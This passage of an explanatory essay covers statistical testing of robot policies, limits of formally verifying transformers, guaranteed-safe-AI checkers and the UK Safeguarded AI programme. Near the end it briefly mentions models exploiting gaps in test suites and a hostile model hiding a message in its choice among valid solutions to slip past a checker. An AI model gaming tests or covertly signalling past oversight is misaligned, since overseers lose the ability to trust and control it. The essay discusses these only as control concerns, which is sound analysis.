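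On a real arm, LEAP completed 13 of 15 attempts to put a ball in a bowl and the bowl on a plate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm directly, completed 5. The researchers also recorded 30 attempts by human teleoperators, half of them successful. LEAP predicted every outcome correctly before the robot replayed the motion, while GPT-6 Astra was right about only two. Calling every attempt a success would have been right 15 times, so we can't learn much about the language model from this strange result. LEAP's predictions are more informative, and they show how a specification could screen the actions of a policy cloned from people.

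Fan and colleagues note that a certificate doesn't establish that the cup's true weight lies in the assumed range, that the arm follows its commands, that the rules hold between the moments checked, or that real contact matches the friction formula. In the simulated benchmark RoboDojo, LEAP executed only certified motions and succeeded in 73.8% of episodes. The failures include cases where it found no motion to certify.

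A specification can also be too strict. The researchers converted recorded robot tasks into specifications and checked other recordings of the same tasks against them. Of the 58 recordings that failed the check, 28 had video, and all 28 showed the robot succeeding at the task. Some limits, such as the size of a container, came from the demonstrations and didn't transfer when the objects changed. In LEAP, a language model writes the specification, so somebody has to check that it matches what the user wanted.

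### How much do 18 runs without a collision show?

If nobody can write a specification or model the camera, testing is still possible. After 18 clean runs, the largest collision rate $p$ that can't be ruled out with 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{18} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/18} \approx 0.153$$

FEARL had no collisions in its runs on the real robot, which puts its collision rate at no more than 15%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 runs without a collision, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 2,995.

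When there are some failures, the same reasoning gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, the largest failure rate that would still produce as few failures as were observed 5% of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends this method because the textbook formula is unreliable for rates near 0 and 1. For 18 runs without a collision, the textbook formula gives an upper limit of zero on the collision rate. Vincent and colleagues use a slightly tighter version that adds a random number to the count of successes, so two people with identical data can report different bounds.

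These calculations work for policies of any size, but only if the runs are independent and the conditions stay the same. Vincent and colleagues warn against testing until enough runs have succeeded, or continuing to test as the light changes at sunset. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that runs may share a set-up or an operator. If all 18 outcomes depended entirely on the same lighting, they would count as one run, and one collision-free run gives an upper bound of 95% on the collision rate.

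Comparing two policies takes even more testing. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one with 80% power takes about 356 runs of each policy. Newer methods try to reduce the number of runs. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) lets testers stop early under fixed rules and counts partial success, while *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines real runs with simulated ones.

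Statistical methods can also cover far more situations than proofs. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, a quadrotor controller that didn't use a camera passed such a test in a set of start states 224 times larger than the set that a mathematical method could certify.

### When the scene changes

A statistical bound holds only for the conditions tested, so Vincent and colleagues tested a diffusion policy in new conditions. The policy had learned from people how to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with only the cup on the table during training. When other objects were added, none of them red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 runs, which puts its success rate in those conditions above 64.1% with 95% confidence. With a second red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the lower bound fell to 3.5%.

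The researchers had expected the red object to cause trouble, but such guesses are often wrong. In simulation, a policy that picks up a can did much worse when the can was lime green and the floor beige. A policy that lifts a cube still did well when the cube was blue, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

Even a small share of unfamiliar scenes weakens a bound considerably. Suppose one run in ten takes place in conditions that the tests didn't include, and nothing is known about the robot's behaviour there. In the worst case it collides every time, and the limit from the 18 runs rises to

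$$0.9 \times 15.3\% + 0.1 \times 100\% \approx 24\%$$

With 2,995 clean test runs instead of 18, the limit would still be just over 10%, because more runs in the old conditions provide no information about the new ones. It helps to detect when conditions have changed. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes a way to check new observations against the model used in the proof. In two case studies, this check could distinguish familiar environments from shifted ones. It can warn the operator that the old guarantee may no longer apply, but it doesn't make the robot safe in the new environment.

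### A glass near the edge of the table

A person clearing a table avoids leaving a glass half over the edge. A policy cloned from that person may learn to avoid this too, but hardly any of the guarantees would show whether it had. Corsi and colleagues name this as a limitation of FEARL, because its rules can refer only to what the simple sensors measure, and lidar distance readings aren't enough to distinguish a glass from a book.

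LEAP could express the rule, for example as "the base of the glass stays at least 10 cm from the edge". The certificate would rely on image models to recognise and locate the glass and to locate the edge, and nobody has verified those models. If they misclassify the glass as a plastic beaker, the robot might satisfy every condition and still put the glass in danger. Somebody also has to think of the rule and similar ones for knives, candles and hot pans.

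Testing has an advantage here because it doesn't need a formula. A person can watch each run and record whether the robot left the glass somewhere sensible, and the Clopper–Pearson bound applies to those judgments just as it does to collision sensor readings. After 299 independent runs without a badly placed glass, the rate of such mistakes is below 1% with 95% confidence, for the tables, glasses and lighting in those runs. This is probably good enough for breakable glasses, but it isn't for a robot that hands hot drinks to children, and there is currently no proof that could replace testing.

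## What do these difficulties imply for language models trained on human text?

A person can judge whether a robot put a glass in a sensible place even if nobody can write down the rule. The same problem arises with almost everything language models write. Like many robot policies, these models start by imitating people. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast collection of mostly human text.

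### Next-token prediction as behaviour cloning

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) sets out the correspondence exactly. The state is the prompt $z$ plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token $a_h$, and the policy $\pi$ gives every possible token a probability. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a_h \mid z, a_{1:h-1})$$

over the collected texts. This is behaviour cloning with a logarithmic loss, and the demonstrators are the writers.

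The logarithmic loss avoids the averaging that steered a car into a broken-down vehicle. If 70% of writers finish a sentence one way and 30% another, the loss is smallest when the model gives the two endings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But if the 30% are wrong, a model that samples from these probabilities repeats their mistake 30% of the time.

Errors can compound in text as they do in driving. Once a model has written a strange sentence, it has to continue from text that no person would have written. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* attributes this compounding to practical causes such as the architecture, the data and the optimisation, though some researchers have suspected a fundamental flaw in next-token prediction. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the logarithmic loss can prevent errors from growing with length if some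 setting of the network's weights reproduces the demonstrators exactly. Otherwise, growth is still avoidable in principle, but there is a limit to how much any efficient algorithm can reduce it. Language models probably fall into the second case, because no network is likely to reproduce all human writers exactly.

The comparison with driving is weaker here because the demonstrators' goals vary more. Nearly all drivers want to arrive without a crash, while the people who wrote the training text include scientists, novelists, advertisers and scammers. No single reward explains what they all wrote, and a method that assumes every demonstrator is safe would be useless. The prompt also affects which kind of writer the model imitates, so its behaviour in one context is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

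Later training weakens the comparison further. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (more training on selected examples) as imitation. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) applies it even to next-token prediction. The model writes out its reasoning, then earns a reward only if its prediction matches the real next token. Because people supplied the token but didn't demonstrate the reasoning, theorems that compare a clone with its demonstrators, such as the online-imitation bound on rare events, don't cover what a model learns this way.

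### A simple environment until somebody reads the answer

When a language model only produces text, its environment is much easier to model than a road. Each action adds one token to the end of the text, so a proof that the model never prints a certain password would not need equations of motion or a model of sensor faults. *PRISE* (2024) makes the same contrast with robotics, where the controlled system has an internal state of its own.

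Proving what happens after somebody reads the text would require a model of the reader, which is far harder to build than a model of the car in front. The car in front can at worst brake as hard as its tyres allow, but there is no comparable limit on what people might do with an answer.

The specification problem is also worse for language models. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world. Forbidding advice that the model believes to be harmful would require reading the model's beliefs from its weights, which nobody can do reliably. People also disagree about what counts as harm. An easily measured substitute may match their judgment in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a system optimises for the substitute. Courtesy in driving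 is similarly hard to define, but a collision is easy to define.

Flawed data causes much the same trouble in text as in driving. A model trained on insecure code can learn to write insecure code, just as a driving policy trained on tailgaters learns to tailgate. Text contains a wider range of bad examples, and some of the writers meant to deceive. But text is probably better training data in one respect, because it often includes explanations of what is wrong with a mistake, which recordings of driving lack.

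Statistical testing is easier for language models than for robots, because a developer can collect millions of answers without wearing out hardware. If about 3 million independent answers contain no failures, the failure rate is below one in a million with 95% confidence. But someone has to judge those answers, and a service that gives a billion answers a day could still fail 1,000 times a day at that rate. The larger problem is that users choose their own prompts, and some try to cause failures. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

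### How hard is it to verify a transformer?

Language models are transformers, networks in which each token can draw information from other tokens through attention. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any input makes a transformer encoder accept, or answer "yes". An encoder reads a whole text and, in this case, answers yes or no. If "yes" means that the text breaks a rule, such an input is a counterexample.

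For the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. It becomes decidable if the encoder calculates with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, but it is still NEXPTIME-hard in some of these cases. That is worse than the NP-completeness of verifying ReLU networks, because NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no fast general algorithm.

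These are worst-case results about encoders, whereas chatbots generate text. A real model also accepts only a limited length of text, so a computer could in principle try every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so a proof about slight changes to one prompt would be even less useful than the proofs about slight changes to one photograph.

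### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved results that cover every possible input to a very small transformer. They trained 151 one-layer models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on each one and count the correct answers.

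They then used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. These models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, then copy whichever number gets the most attention. If the input contains 40 and 37, the 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 37.

Knowing the structure means that not every input has to be checked. Gross and colleagues prove that a model gets an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right. Each of these contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. That leaves at most $64^3$, or about 262,000, combinations to check. More detailed knowledge of the attention mechanism shortens the proof further.

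| Method of proof | Calculations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proved accuracy falls because a proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the matrices behind the part that directs attention, treating each separately and assuming that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large and made the proof worthless. This happened even though the main pattern in that part is about 600 times as strong as the next one. Reachable sets grow in the same way when a tool doesn't track the link between two quantities. Gross and colleagues suspect that large networks often have no short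 explanation of why such errors cancel out.

If the number of calculations kept growing at the same rate, the second method would take about $10^{16}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000, which is manageable, while running the model on every input would take about $4 \times 10^{28}$. A real language model poses bigger obstacles than its vocabulary. It has many layers, in which errors can compound, and no formula defines its correct output the way "the largest number" does here. The proofs also concern average accuracy, so a bound of 95.3% would allow wrong answers on almost 800,000 inputs without identifying them.

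Later work applied the method to transformers that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and other group operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), more detailed explanations again gave better bounds, but the main obstacle to using the method on larger models is that people had to write each proof by hand. The paper suggests deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity in terms of simpler features, but no one has yet built such a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a false or vague explanation yields a poor bound. This seems to describe their present use better than safety certification does.

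*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates a related task, using verification tools to find a circuit, a part of the network that provably agrees with the whole across a continuous range of inputs. The experiments used vision models. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes taking a small network that had learned to add, converting it to a Python program, and proving that the program adds all numbers correctly. The safest way to use such a program is to run it in place of the network, as with a decision tree copied from a network.

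### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose putting a checker between a powerful AI system and the world. The checker needs a world model that predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The system can remain a black box because the checker lets an output through only if it passes verification. The proposal resembles the shields for learned driving policies, applied to problems as different as power grids and medical research.

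The guarantee depends on the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A plan that is provably safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

over $n$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

Critics say that nobody can build good enough world models for the dangers that matter most. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of proving that a DNA sequence is harmless. Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be incomplete as long as it is sound. For instance, to rule out infection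 by a virus, one might only need to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, though this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

This is the right kind of answer, and the car-following proofs work the same way, but it helps only if some useful behavior is still safe in the worst case. If a proof about a chatbot had to allow for anything a reader might do with an answer, hardly any useful answer would pass. One commenter on Ammann's post asks how anybody could construct a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

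Another commenter, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI systems to show that guarantees are necessary. This seems to me the most damaging objection, since a proof about a power grid does little to make a chatbot safe. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up, especially if they secure the infrastructure that a dangerous AI might attack.

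Some critics attack a stronger claim than the paper makes. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who works on the British programme described below, points out that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can limit the probability of harm. This answers the objection that certainty about the physical world is impossible, but someone still has to justify the probabilities in the world model.

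### What happened to Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since 2024 through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which David "davidad" Dalrymple, the paper's first author, designed. The original plan was to show that AI could run valuable, safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such checkers.

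ARIA has since cancelled a project to train specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the project's £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects are continuing.

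Ammann, now programme director, set out the new plan in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis. The thesis says that timely international agreement on checkers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One target is software that confines AI agents. A proof about this software can remain valid regardless of what the agent does, so nobody has to verify the agent.

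The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now aims mainly to verify things that AI produces. This new focus is sensible, because software is much easier to specify and model than a power grid affected by people and weather. But the programme has postponed the harder test of guaranteeing what AI does in the physical world.

### Checking the proof instead of the prover

Verifying a model's output can work well, as an example from mathematics shows. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and verifying it did not require proving anything about Claude itself.

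In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certify the result on four grounds:

- The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
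- Several independent proof checkers accept the proof. Two of them come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that can't run as a program, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have affected them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules passed Lean's own checker and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The checkers would have rejected the proof if any step were wrong, so it doesn't matter whether Claude learned bad habits from human mathematicians.

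Only the first ground depends on human judgment. People had written the formal statement before the proof existed, as part of a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Alpöge's release also proves a more general hypothesis, which required new statements of its own. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows how much small details matter in those statements. Two of them cover only points whose real part is strictly greater than 0. If they also covered points whose real part is 0, known zeros there would make them false. A checker can't verify that a statement means what mathematicians intend, so somebody has to read it.

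Software is the next easiest case. Ammann's thesis cites seL4, an operating system core used in a project whose verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. The proofs assume that the hardware works as described. Amazon's cloud division uses both proofs and tests for Cedar, a language for specifying who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then run tests to compare the production code with the model. The tests could miss an important difference between the two.

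A weak specification can make a proof about code worthless. Suppose someone asks a language model for a sorting program and requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies this. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Those two requirements are enough for sorting, but nobody can list every requirement for an online shop or a medical records system so neatly.

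No formula captures even part of what matters most in advice. If somebody asks whether to take a job in another city, a model could prove from the figures given that the salary would leave £900 a month after rent, but not that the person will be glad they moved. An AI agent that books travel can be partly verified. A checker can block every payment over £500, much as a small verified network can stop a robot from driving into a wall, but it can't confirm that the hotel suits the traveller. Unlike a failed proof, a bad booking may be impossible to undo.

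If a problem has many correct solutions, a hostile model could encode a message in its choice among them. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The model could then only return that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information.

### Does AI remove the cost of proving?

AI has made proofs much easier to write. No team of people would have written 17 million lines of Lean for one theorem. Dalrymple also expects proof checkers to be useful for training, because a model can exploit gaps in a set of tests, but a proof has to cover every case.

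Writing is only part of the difficulty of proofs about neural networks. A proof that runs the four-number transformer on every input is easy to write, but the same kind of proof becomes impractically long for larger models. If a network has no short explanation, there may be no short proof for an AI to find. A better prover also can't determine whether a road is icy or a lidar beam will bounce off a shiny wall, so people still have to compare the world model with measurements.

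The specification problem remains too, and it matters more as proofs get easier to produce. Ammann writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit these with special care. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ. For car following, a regulator could use a model to find gaps that are safe under one braking assumption but unsafe under another. The regulator would still have to decide which assumption to adopt, and how much slower traffic people should accept in return.
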